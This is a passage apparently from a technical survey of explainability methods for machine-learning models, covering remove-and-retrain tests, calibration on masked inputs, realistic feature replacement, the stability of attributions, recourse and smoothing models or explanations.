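The replacement colour is present throughout the new networks' training, so inputs containing it should no longer be unlike the training data. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting to average out chance differences.

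Results on ImageNet strongly supported retraining. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.68% of unaltered photographs. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining, but retrained networks reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore contained enough information to classify most of the images, and most of the original fall occurred because the network had not been trained on such images.

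Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset to show how removing features without retraining the model can mislead. Only four of the dataset's 16 features were informative, and they tested a ranking that put the features in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the uninformative features, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until they began removing the informative features.

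In ROAR tests on three collections of photographs, the popular methods of gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy gradients, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did much better.

#### A test of different networks

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the networks they evaluated were not the ones that produced the attributions. They argued that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) objected that scores from retrained networks indicate how well a method finds the dataset's key features, more than how well it explains a particular network.

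Redundant features illustrate the objection. Suppose x1 and x2 both equal the label, and a network uses only x1. A faithful explanation ranks x1 first. When x1 is removed, a new network learns to use x2 and is still always right, so ROAR does not count the explanation as faithful. Hooker and colleagues recognised this problem and tested several levels of removal so that accuracy would eventually fall. Testing several levels reveals the redundancy, but it does not show which of the two features the original network used.

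ROAR can also reward an explanation that contains no information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with an input of two independent random bits, where the label equals the first bit. Suppose a badly trained network relies on the second bit. An accurate explanation ranks the second bit highest, but a new network trained without that bit still has perfect accuracy. An explanation that always ranks the first bit highest, regardless of the network, gets the best possible ROAR score, because removing that bit lowers the new network's accuracy to 50%.

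The shape of the removed area matters too. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, choosing the pixels without reference to the network. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered and 28% accurate when they formed a single rectangle. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can infer much of what a scattered mask hides.

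Blurring an attribution map makes its mask more like a rectangle. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring uses only the map, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the network.

The theorem does not rule out another explanation of the improvement. If a map is noisy, blurring can make its ranking more accurate without adding information, just as averaging repeated measurements does. The rectangles are clearer evidence of a bias because they involve no attribution. ROAR is still useful for finding which parts of an image contain information about the label, but it is a poor test of which parts a given network used.

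### Calibrating the network on masked inputs

More recent work keeps the original network and corrects its outputs. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so 80% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.8 are correct, for example. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that networks are often badly calibrated on masked inputs, and studied how this affects explanations.

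They define the predictive power v(S) of a set of features S as the amount by which seeing those features lowers the network's average loss, compared with hiding everything. For the usual loss and a fixed replacement such as black, they show that

v(S) = KL(P_Y ‖ f_∅) + I(f_S; Y) − CE(f_S)

Here f_S is the network's output when only S is visible, f_∅ is its output when everything is hidden, Y is the correct label, and P_Y is the class frequencies. KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term is therefore the bias of the network's response to a blank input. The second is the information the output contains about the label, and the third is the calibration error.

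Most users want to know how much information the revealed pixels contain about the label, and only the second term measures this. Suppose two classes are equally common, but the network gives a blank image a probability of 0.9 for one of them. Revealing a certain patch of the background always brings the output to 0.5. The patch contains no information about the label, so the second term is zero. The third is also zero, because 0.5 is correct on average. But the first term is 0.51, so the patch gets substantial credit for correcting the network's output for the blank image. For comparison, a perfect classifier's output would contain 0.69 units of information about the label on the same scale.

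#### One temperature for each level of masking

The usual way to calibrate a network is to divide all its logits by one number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the network less confident. Researchers choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples set aside for the purpose.

Decker and colleagues propose ReCalX, which fits a separate temperature for each level of masking. One temperature might apply when up to 10% of the features are hidden, another from 10% to 20%, and so on. They fitted each temperature on 200 examples, with ten masked versions of each example. The table shows the largest calibration error at any masking level for four ImageNet classifiers when masked features are replaced with black.

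| Network | Original | One temperature, fitted on complete images | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Calibrating the Vision Transformer only on complete images made it worse on masked ones. On tabular data, ReCalX reduced the largest error by 7% to 92%.

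The explanations changed as well, becoming more stable for every image network and method in the comparison. On a dataset about electricity prices, Decker and colleagues removed the three features with the highest average Shapley values and retrained the network. Its loss rose by 33% when the ranking came from ReCalX and by 24% when it came from the original outputs. This suggests that the features ranked highest with ReCalX matter more for predicting the label. Because the test retrains the network, it does not show that the original network relied on them more.

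#### A bound that allows everything

Decker and colleagues also give a guarantee for individual explanations. Let φ be the explanation of the original network and φ* the one it would receive if it were perfectly calibrated on every masked input. With d features, they state that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/d)·‖φ − φ*‖² ≤ 2·CE_max + √(8·ln(1/δ))

where CE_max is the largest calibration error for any set of visible features.

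For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the second term is about 4.9. A Shapley value of a probability always lies between −1 and 1, so two such values differ by at most 2 and the left side cannot exceed 4. The bound is therefore uninformative at 95% confidence, however well calibrated the network is. Even with no calibration error, when the two explanations are identical, the second term falls below 4 only if the confidence is below about 86%.

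The first term alone limits the average error over inputs. Pinsker's inequality implies that the average squared error in a class probability is at most half the calibration error. A Shapley value is an average of differences between pairs of probabilities. If the probabilities in a pair have errors a and b, the squared error of their difference is (a − b)², which is at most 2a² + 2b². The average squared error of a Shapley value is therefore at most 2·CE_max.

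ReCalX lowers this limit for the ResNet-50 from 0.84 to 0.026, if the measured errors hold for every mask of a given size. A limit of 0.026 corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.16 per feature, which is still large for an image with many patches. However, the reduction supports the claim that better calibration on masked inputs brings the two explanations closer.

#### Whose confidence the explanation describes

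A temperature never changes which class has the highest score, so ReCalX preserves the network's decisions, including those on masked inputs, but it does change the attributions. Suppose the small model x1 + x1·x2 is the logit of a two-class network, and the fitted temperature is 1 for the complete input and 2 when one feature is hidden. The probability without x2 is then 0.62 instead of 0.73, so the occlusion attribution of x2 rises from 0.15 to 0.26. The attribution of x1 stays at 0.38.

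The new numbers describe a rescaled score that the deployed network does not return. They also depend on the correct labels, which the investigator used to fit the temperatures. Someone who takes the first view would want the explanation to include any overconfidence on masked inputs, because it is part of how the network behaves.

### Correcting the skew towards one class

Since a temperature cannot change the predicted class, it cannot stop a network from answering "healthy" too often on masked scans. Sridhar and colleagues propose a more flexible correction called MCal. It replaces the list of logits z with

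R(z) = W·z + b

where W is a matrix and b a list of numbers. They fit both so that the corrected output on a masked input predicts the class that the network chose for the complete input. They recommend a separate correction for each level of masking.

In tests on medical images, exam questions and tables of patient data, MCal consistently reduced missingness bias, often by more than retraining the network on masked inputs or changing its architecture. A single correction for all levels of masking usually did worse than retraining.

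One measure of missingness bias compares how often the network predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs. A difference is not always an error. If 60% of patients are healthy, the best guess about a completely black scan is always "healthy", which gives a bias of 0.51 on this measure. A network that guessed "healthy" at random 60% of the time would have no bias but would be wrong more often. Accuracy is therefore an important check, and MCal did not reduce it at any level of masking.

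The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected network had better sufficiency, meaning that the score fell less when only the top-ranked patches remained. But MCal trains the output to keep its original class under masking, so the score should fall less whichever patches remain. If masking never changed the output, any explanation would have perfect sufficiency. Sridhar and colleagues also report that the score fell less when the top-ranked patches were removed. They treat this as robustness, but it also means lower comprehensiveness, which counts against an explanation.

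Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier. It can change the predicted class for a masked input, and sometimes for a complete one. But it stays closer to the original network than ReCalX does in one respect, because it is trained on the network's own decisions instead of the correct labels. In effect, it uses the response to a masked image to estimate what the network would predict for the whole image. This fits the second view, which concerns only decisions about real inputs.

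### Replacing features with realistic values

Another approach leaves the network alone and makes the altered inputs more realistic. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways to define the score when only the features in S are visible. The marginal version fills in the hidden features from a reference distribution, whatever the visible ones are. The conditional version is the average in SHAP's original definition, which takes the visible features into account:

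v(S) = E[f(X), given that X_S = x_S]

The two generally give different Shapley values unless the features are independent.

For the three models with x1 = x2, suppose each feature averages zero. The conditional Shapley values at (1, 1) are then (0.5, 0.5) for all three, because the value of either feature determines the other. Models that agree on all real inputs therefore receive the same explanation, as the second view requires. However, x2 gets half the credit for the output of a model that never uses it.

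Conditional averages are hard to estimate for images, so researchers use generative models to produce realistic alternatives. Ademi and colleagues' method, POMELO, adapts LIME to use such a model. A generator makes hundreds of variations of a portrait, usually changing the whole picture. POMELO scores each patch of a variation from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the original patch. It then fits a linear surrogate that predicts the network's score from these similarities.

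Real portraits scored 413 on this scale, and pictures from two such generators scored 398 and 415, so they were about as typical as real ones. Filling each patch with its own average colour is much simpler and did nearly as well, scoring 423. Generating 1,000 variations took about 5 seconds with one generator and 35 seconds with the other, compared with 2 seconds for LIME's usual patches.

POMELO's explanations overlapped better with the areas that people had marked as hair, but this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Tests of faithfulness had no clear winner. When Ademi and colleagues deleted or restored pixels in order of importance, each kind of replacement did best in tests that filled the gaps the same way. For example, a test with black patches favoured explanations made with black patches.

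Ademi and colleagues describe POMELO as explaining the model and the data distribution together. If every blond person in the training data had blue eyes, the generator would change hair and eyes together. The explanation would then highlight the eyes even if the network used only the hair. This could alert a developer to a suspicious correlation in the data, but it would be wrong about which pixels the network used.

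### Training on masked inputs

If a network sees masked inputs throughout training, the training directly shapes its responses to them. Some architectures also allow an investigator to remove a feature without replacing it with other values. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* reports that dropping patches from the input of a Vision Transformer substantially reduced missingness bias. However, Sridhar and colleagues found that built-in support for missing values could increase the bias of a tree-based model on tabular data.

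Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B to restore hidden words. It hid each word with a probability that varied from 0 to 1, so the model saw texts with anywhere from none to all of their words missing. A word's attribution is the drop in the score when the marker for a hidden word replaces it.

A mask token indicates that an unknown word is present, so masking a word is different from deleting it. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" produces a positive review, while masking it leaves a gap that might contain "not", "very" or "really". Only masking matches the model's training. Even so, that training does not make the effects of separate words add up, so an investigator still has to test combinations.

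The explanations apply to the model people use, with no correction or substitute. The main burden is developing such a model. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, whose developers had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The loss in performance therefore seems modest, but the models also differed in data and design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of masking.

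Training on masked inputs does not help someone who has to explain an existing network. Further training would produce a new network, which might reach the same decisions for different reasons.

### Which model each remedy explains

| Remedy | Outputs used | Does the result explain the original network? |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Those of newly trained networks | No, it tests which features are informative about the label |
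| ReCalX | The original outputs, rescaled | Partly: the classes are unchanged, but the confidence is not |
| MCal | The original outputs, transformed | Indirectly, as an estimate of its decisions about complete inputs |
| Conditional Shapley values and POMELO | The original outputs | Yes, but mixed with correlations in the data |
| Further training on masked inputs | Those of a changed network | No, it explains the changed network |
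| Masking from the start of training | The original outputs | Yes |

For the photograph of the dog, the best remedy depends on what the investigator wants to claim. The investigator needs no remedy to claim that a grey square over the face lowers the score by 0.5. To claim that the network relied on the face, the investigator could also replace it with a blur, the average colour and a generated patch in turn. If the score falls by a similar amount each time, the missing face is the most likely cause, because the replacements have little else in common.

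A generated patch can cause the opposite error from a grey square, making an important region seem unimportant. A good generator may use the ears and body as context and fill the gap with a dog's face. The score may then stay at 0.9 even if the network relies entirely on faces. The investigator would have to check what the generator drew, or have it draw something realistic without a dog's face, such as a dog looking away from the camera.

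## Stable explanations, smoother models and the cost to faithfulness

When two nearly identical inputs get different explanations, the cause may be the explanation method or the network itself.

The function max(x1, x2) has a correct explanation that changes abruptly. Its score is 1.01 at both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), which are only 0.014 apart, but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. Both gradients are correct, because a tiny increase in a feature raises the score only if that feature is the larger one. The Shapley values with a baseline of zero are also correct, as shares of the total score, but they barely change, from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51).

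When two runs of LIME on the same photograph disagree, the random samples must be the cause, since the network and the input are the same both times. If an explanation changes between two similar inputs, an investigator can therefore run the method twice on each input and check how well each explanation predicts the network's responses near that input. If the runs agree and the predictions are accurate, the change comes from the network.

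### Measuring stability

Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, measure instability as the average squared distance between the explanation φ(x) of an input and the explanations of inputs x′ drawn from around it:

E[‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖²]

A constant explanation gets a perfect result of zero. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) tested how useful such an explanation is. They scored reliability as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in an explanation, and measured usefulness by training a linear model on the features the explanation ranked highest. The constant explanation had a reliability of 1, but its linear model explained none of the variation in the data. The gradient multiplied by the input had a reliability over time of only 0.21, but its linear model explained 87% of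 the variation.

Their comparison of established methods is less convincing. One of the reported average distances is negative, which their definition does not allow. On all three datasets in the comparison, random attributions also changed less from one time step to the next than integrated gradients did. One of their own methods came out best because its attributions, by construction, do not change at all between time steps.

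Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, found that consistency and fidelity can rank language models in opposite orders. They measured the average similarity between SHAP explanations of texts with the same label. On sentences from film reviews, RoBERTa scored 0.20 and BERT, an earlier language model, scored 0.11. But masking the five words that SHAP ranked highest lowered BERT's confidence by 0.020 and RoBERTa's by only 0.0025. (The paper also describes this second measure as a correlation, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

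This kind of consistency differs from stability. One review may be positive because of the acting and another because of the script, so their explanations should differ. Replacing some words with synonyms lowered BERT's score from 0.11 to 0.09, but this score compares reworded reviews with each other. Comparing each review with its own rewording would test stability better.

### Why smooth models have stable explanations

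Khan and colleagues define the astuteness of an explanation method as the probability that it gives similar explanations to similar inputs:

P(‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ λ·‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r)

Both inputs come from the data, and λ sets how fast the explanation may change. The definition mirrors probabilistic Lipschitzness, which allows the model's score to change faster than L for at most a fraction α of nearby pairs. Khan and colleagues prove that if a model has this property, SHAP with a baseline of zero has an astuteness of at least 1 − β for

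λ = 2·√d·L

where d is the number of features and β is at least α.

The proof uses the fact that each Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two scores, one with the feature and one without it. If the input moves by a distance t, each score changes by at most L·t, so each difference changes by at most 2L·t. The weights add up to 1, so the Shapley value also changes by at most 2L·t. With d features, the distance between the two lists of Shapley values is at most √d times this amount, which gives a λ of 2√d·L. This is 6.3·L for ten features and 776·L for a photograph with 150,528 input values.

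The weak point is β, the fraction of exceptions after masking. SHAP runs the model on inputs with some features set to zero, and the model may be rougher there than on real data. Khan and colleagues state that β approaches α when exact zeros are very rare in the data. This condition seems to point the wrong way, because α then measures nothing about masked inputs. Consider

f(x1, x2) = x1 + max(0, 1 − 2·x2)·sin(1000·x1)

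with data in which both features lie between 0.5 and 1. On the data, f is simply x1, so L is 1 and there are no exceptions. But the Shapley value of x1 is x1 + ½·sin(1000·x1), whose slope can reach 501, while the theorem would limit it to 2.8. The model has to be smooth on masked inputs as well as real ones.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, avoid this problem by assuming that the model has Lipschitz constant L everywhere. They split an explanation into two steps, removing features and then summarising the resulting scores. Replacing the removed features with a fixed baseline or random values from the population leaves each score with Lipschitz constant L. Summarising the scores then multiplies the largest possible change by at most 2·√d for occlusion, Shapley values and Banzhaf values.

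More realistic replacements weaken the guarantee. If the replacement values depend on the visible features, a small change in those features also changes the replacements. The constant becomes L + 2BM, where B is the largest size of the score and M limits how fast the distribution of the missing features can change. For two standardised Gaussian features with L = 1 and B = 1, the constant is about 2.2 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 11 at 0.99.

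The same replacements make explanations more stable when the model changes. If two models' scores differ by at most ε, their attributions differ by at most 2·√d·ε. The scores have to be this close on every possible input with a fixed baseline, but only on realistic inputs with conditional averages. A developer who retrains a model and a user who re-enters slightly different data may therefore prefer different ways of removing features.

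These bounds are hard to apply to a particular network. The 2026 paper *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* notes that computing the exact global Lipschitz constant of a large network is intractable.

The bounds can also be very loose. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, a feature's occlusion and Shapley values both equal its weight times its value, so the explanations change by at most L times the distance between inputs, without the factor of 2·√d.

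A limit on L does not stabilise the gradient, as the example of max(x1, x2) shows.

#### Stable but misleading

Stable SHAP values also imply a smooth model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) points out that SHAP values add up to the score minus a constant. If each of ten SHAP values changes by at most 0.01 within a region, the score therefore changes by at most 0.1 there.

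Even stable SHAP values can mislead. In an example from the same paper, a model predicts heart disease, and the SHAP value for age rises with age among 50 patients similar to the one under study. Yet raising this patient's age, with everything else fixed, lowers the predicted risk. Age interacts with other features, such as chest pain during exercise, so changing it also changes their SHAP values. A plot of the SHAP values for age leaves these changes out. In an additive model, where each feature has a separate effect, the plot would show exactly how the prediction changes with age.

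### When the score jumps

If a model's score jumps, an explanation that tracks the score has to jump with it. Sengupta and colleagues turn this into an impossibility theorem. They call an explanation locally faithful at x if there is some c > 0 such that, for every nearby x′,

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≥ c·|f(x) − f(x′)|

Suppose inputs arbitrarily close to x have scores that differ from f(x) by at least 0.5. Their explanations must then differ from φ(x) by at least 0.5·c, so the explanation cannot be stable at x.

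The proof is correct, but the condition is a poor definition of faithfulness. For a linear score w·x, the gradient is w everywhere, so it stays the same when the score changes. It therefore fails the condition, although it describes the model perfectly. Sengupta and colleagues use this case as their example of perfect stability. An explanation that only repeated the score would meet the condition.

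The theorem is more informative about SHAP, which meets the condition automatically because changes in the SHAP values must add up to the change in the score. This matters for networks too, even though a ReLU network has no true jumps. If the score changes by 0.5 between two almost identical inputs, the SHAP values must change by at least 0.5 in total, and an explanation method that didn't show this would omit a real change in the network's output.

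### Advice that cannot vary continuously

Continuous explanations can also conflict with recourse, for reasons unrelated to roughness. Recourse is advice that helps a person change a decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an attribution recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that is within the person's reach and improves the outcome enough. If several changes qualify, the attribution may point towards any of them, and if none does, any attribution is allowed. They prove that for essentially any way of defining "enough" in terms of the score, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

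Their simplest example is f(x) = x². Suppose a user can change x by at most 1 and wants to raise the score by at least 0.5.

1. Moving right by 1 changes the score by 2x + 1, which is enough if x is at least −0.25.
2. Moving left by 1 changes it by 1 − 2x, which is enough if x is at most 0.25.
3. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25.
4. A continuous attribution has to pass through zero somewhere in between. There it gives the user no direction, although moving either way would work.

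SmoothGrad returns 2x for the function x², so it fails at exactly x = 0. Making the model smoother would not help, because the function is already very smooth.

Fokkema and colleagues describe a similar problem that can occur with photographs. An automatic check accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness, scored as the squared difference between their average brightness. If the two averages are equal, the gradient is zero for every pixel, even though making the background either lighter or darker would raise the score. For one rejected picture, none of the methods they tested, including LIME and SHAP, gave a useful direction.

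Counterfactuals always provide recourse when it is available, so they cannot also guarantee continuity. Suppose a model rejects everyone inside a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin and accepts everyone else. The nearest accepted point to (0.01, 0) is (1, 0), and the nearest one to (−0.01, 0) is (−1, 0). These two applicants are almost identical but get opposite advice, which is correct in both cases.

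The conflict disappears if the accepted region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted points stays inside the region. Every rejected input then has a single nearest accepted point, and this point moves continuously with the input. The accepted region of a linear classifier is convex, and so is the circle if the model accepts only the people inside it.

Fokkema and colleagues suggest two other solutions. If the model is linear in some more abstract features, the explanation can use those. Or the explanation can list several options instead of one. For x², it could offer both directions when x is between −0.25 and 0.25, so it would never have to pass through zero, although one option would still disappear at each end of that range. They also consider ignoring the problem because ambiguous inputs, like the centre of the circle, are rare, but many people could be near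 such an input, and each would have a close neighbour with very different advice.

When a model does require a choice between recourse and stability, they prioritize recourse. This seems right for an applicant, who needs advice that works more than advice that resembles what a similar applicant would get.

### Heatmaps that change while the output does not

A heatmap can change completely even when the score stays almost the same. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to photographs so that their heatmaps closely resembled those of unrelated photographs. A picture of a dog, for example, could have the heatmap of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by around 0.001. This worked for six explanation methods on a 16-layer ImageNet network, with 100 photographs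 for each method, and three other networks gave comparable results.

Their explanation is geometric. All the inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends, the gradient turns as the input moves along it, even though the score is constant. Let n(x) be the gradient scaled to length 1, κ the largest curvature of the surface in the area, and D the length of the shortest path along the surface between two inputs. Then

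‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ κ·D

If the surface is a circle of radius 5, its curvature is 0.2, so moving 0.1 along it changes the direction of the gradient by at most 0.02. If the radius is 0.05, the curvature is 20 and the bound is 2, which restricts nothing because two directions can't differ by more than 2. For max(x1, x2), the surface has a sharp corner where x1 = x2, so the gradient flips there.

The bound also means that a large change over a short path requires high curvature somewhere along it. Paiton and colleagues found that decision boundaries are mostly flat, which is compatible with this because an optimiser needs only a few strongly curved directions. But two inputs can be close in a straight line and far apart along the surface, so a changed heatmap alone does not measure the curvature.

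For the gradient method, the new heatmap is the correct gradient at the altered photograph, so it accurately describes how the network would respond to extremely small further changes. It is a mistake to read it as a description of what the network recognised in the picture.

### Smoothing the explanation

One remedy is to leave the network alone and smooth its explanations. SmoothGrad does this by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input. Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing each ReLU with a rounded version called softplus, only while computing the explanation:

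softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz))/β

A smaller β makes the corner rounder. The effect on the earlier example is easy to calculate because max(x1, x2) equals x2 + max(0, x1 − x2).

| β | Gradient at (1.01, 1) | Gradient at (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1,000 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) |
| 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |

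With β = 10, the two explanations are almost the same. They are less accurate for tiny changes, but they describe changes of about 0.1 reasonably well, and changes of that size can easily change which feature is larger. Too much smoothing causes new errors. At (3, 1), β = 1 gives x2 a slope of 0.12, although x2 would have to rise by 2 before it affected the score.

For a network with a single unit, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the softplus gradient equals the average ReLU gradient under a particular bell-shaped noise. For deeper networks, they only observed that softplus and SmoothGrad produce similar heatmaps. Softplus takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. Both recovered much of the original heatmap from altered photographs, and both were considerably harder to manipulate than the plain gradient. Neither method changes the network, so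 its accuracy stays the same. Recovering the original heatmap is evidence of stability, but it is little evidence of how well the heatmap predicts the network's responses.

#### Masks that work for every class

*Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (Lim, Lee and Kim, 2021) proposed RelEx, which searches for a mask that works for a whole neighbourhood of an image. The mask gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. It should be small and keep the probability of the chosen class high when multiplied with many noisy copies of the image, while the parts it leaves out should give that class a low probability.

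Lim and colleagues measured fidelity by combining how well the highlighted pixels preserve the class score with how far that score falls without them. On adversarially altered photographs, RelEx had a fidelity score between 0.94 and 0.97 out of 1 for an ordinary ResNet-50, while no other method scored above 0.18. For an adversarially trained network, RelEx's fidelity score fell from 0.78 to 0.56 as the alterations grew.

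These scores are not strong evidence of faithfulness, because RelEx directly optimises almost the same two quantities. In another experiment, Lim and colleagues took 400 CIFAR-10 pictures from a single class and used RelEx to explain each of the ten possible classes. The masked pictures scored close to 1 for all ten. They see this as a strength, since RelEx can find evidence for any class. It seems more likely that the optimiser can use the mask to create evidence, much as an adversarial perturbation does. If masks can make the network assign a picture to any class, they are a poor guide to why it predicted a particular one.

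RelEx was not especially stable either. Its masks for the original and altered versions of a photograph were about as similar to each other as other methods' heatmaps were. In the test against ordinary adversarial attacks, when RelEx ran without the noisy copies, its masks were less similar than the heatmaps of every other method.

### Smoothing the model

The alternative is to train a network that is easier to explain. Khan and colleagues retrained a network with a limit on its Lipschitz constant and found that SHAP explanations of nearby points became more alike in length and direction. Lin and colleagues also report that improving a model's Lipschitz regularity made its attributions more stable.

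ExpO, short for Explanation-based Optimization, builds the quality of explanations into training. Plumb and colleagues add one of two penalties to the usual loss:

- The fidelity penalty fits a linear surrogate around each training example and penalises its squared error. A steep straight line costs nothing, but a bend does.
- The stability penalty is the average squared change in the network's output around each training example. It penalises steepness as well as bends.

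They tested the fidelity penalty on small networks in 2019. The table shows six of their seven regression datasets; the seventh was almost exactly linear. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training, then for ExpO, and lower is better throughout.

| Dataset | Prediction error | Error of LIME's surrogate | Instability of LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.041, 0.011 | 0.0011, 0.0001 |
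| Communities | 0.49, 0.46 | 0.110, 0.079 | 0.022, 0.005 |
| Housing | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.140, 0.057 | 0.0047, 0.0012 |
| Music | 0.72, 0.67 | 0.112, 0.066 | 0.0110, 0.0023 |
| Red wine quality | 0.65, 0.64 | 0.033, 0.003 | 0.0013, 0.0001 |
| Song release year | 0.583, 0.557 | 0.117, 0.029 | 0.0368, 0.0017 |

Surrogates became more accurate and more stable on every dataset in the table, with little or no loss of the models' predictive accuracy. On a dataset for predicting deaths in hospital, the model's accuracy rose from 83.0% to 83.4%, while LIME's surrogate error for one of the two logits fell from 0.182 to 0.051. Explanations from MAPLE, which learns its neighbourhoods from the data, also became more accurate wherever Plumb and colleagues tested them. This suggests the benefit does not depend on using the same neighbourhood for training and explanation.

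The stability penalty had a larger effect on MNIST, where the average distance between the gradient maps of neighbouring images fell from 6.94 to 0.0008 and accuracy stayed at 99%. Some of this fall may only reflect smaller gradients. If a network's gradients shrink a thousandfold, the distances between them do too, even if the pattern of important pixels is as unstable as before.

A user study in the longer version of the paper, *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019), suggests that people notice the improvement. Most participants who preferred the ExpO model mentioned how well the explanation's predicted change matched the actual change, while those who preferred the ordinary model mostly mentioned how quickly they could reach their goal.

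Larger image networks may lose more accuracy, as they did with the slope penalty of Woods and colleagues. That penalty was meant to resist attacks as well as improve explanations, so it is only roughly comparable to ExpO.

#### What happens to the applicant

The earlier credit score, x + 0.01·sin(1000x), illustrates the difference between the two remedies. Smoothing the explanation gives a slope of 1 but leaves the ripples in the lender's model, so an applicant who earns slightly more may still be refused. If the lender instead retrains the model so that the score is x, the slope of 1 is exact, and a raise can no longer turn an approval into a refusal.

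But an explanation of the new model cannot account for a refusal by the old one, even if the two are equally accurate. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) constructs a reliable model and a compromised one that have the same accuracy and calibration in testing. Only a test of their explanations can distinguish the two before deployment.

### Reporting where an explanation holds

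Another option is to leave the model and the explanation unchanged and tell people how far the explanation extends. Günther and colleagues propose "explanation cards" that do this. In one example, a decision tree refuses a loan to an applicant with no savings, and the counterfactual advice is to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice remains valid for any larger amount as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, but a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the decision.

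Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if it comes with a region in which it remains valid. The region could be too small to be useful, but the card would make this obvious. Finding such a region is fairly easy for a decision tree because its rules already divide the inputs into boxes. A large neural network would need verification or sampling, and sampling can miss exceptions.

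Koriche and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be accurate on average over a region and still be wrong where people use it. They tested explanations on the altered inputs that keep the features named in the explanation, which are the cases a reader is most likely to have in mind. On these inputs, LIME's error was higher than that of their own method on 15 of 16 datasets and tied on the other. On one credit dataset, it was six times as high.

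The card for SHAP therefore reports extremes as well as averages. For the heart-disease model, it plots the largest and smallest changes in predicted risk among the 50 patients most similar to the one under study when each patient's age is varied and everything else is held fixed. A doctor can use the SHAP plot to judge how age affects the prediction for similar patients if the two curves are close together. When they are far apart, as they were for the patient whose predicted risk fell with age, the card includes a warning against reading the plot that way.
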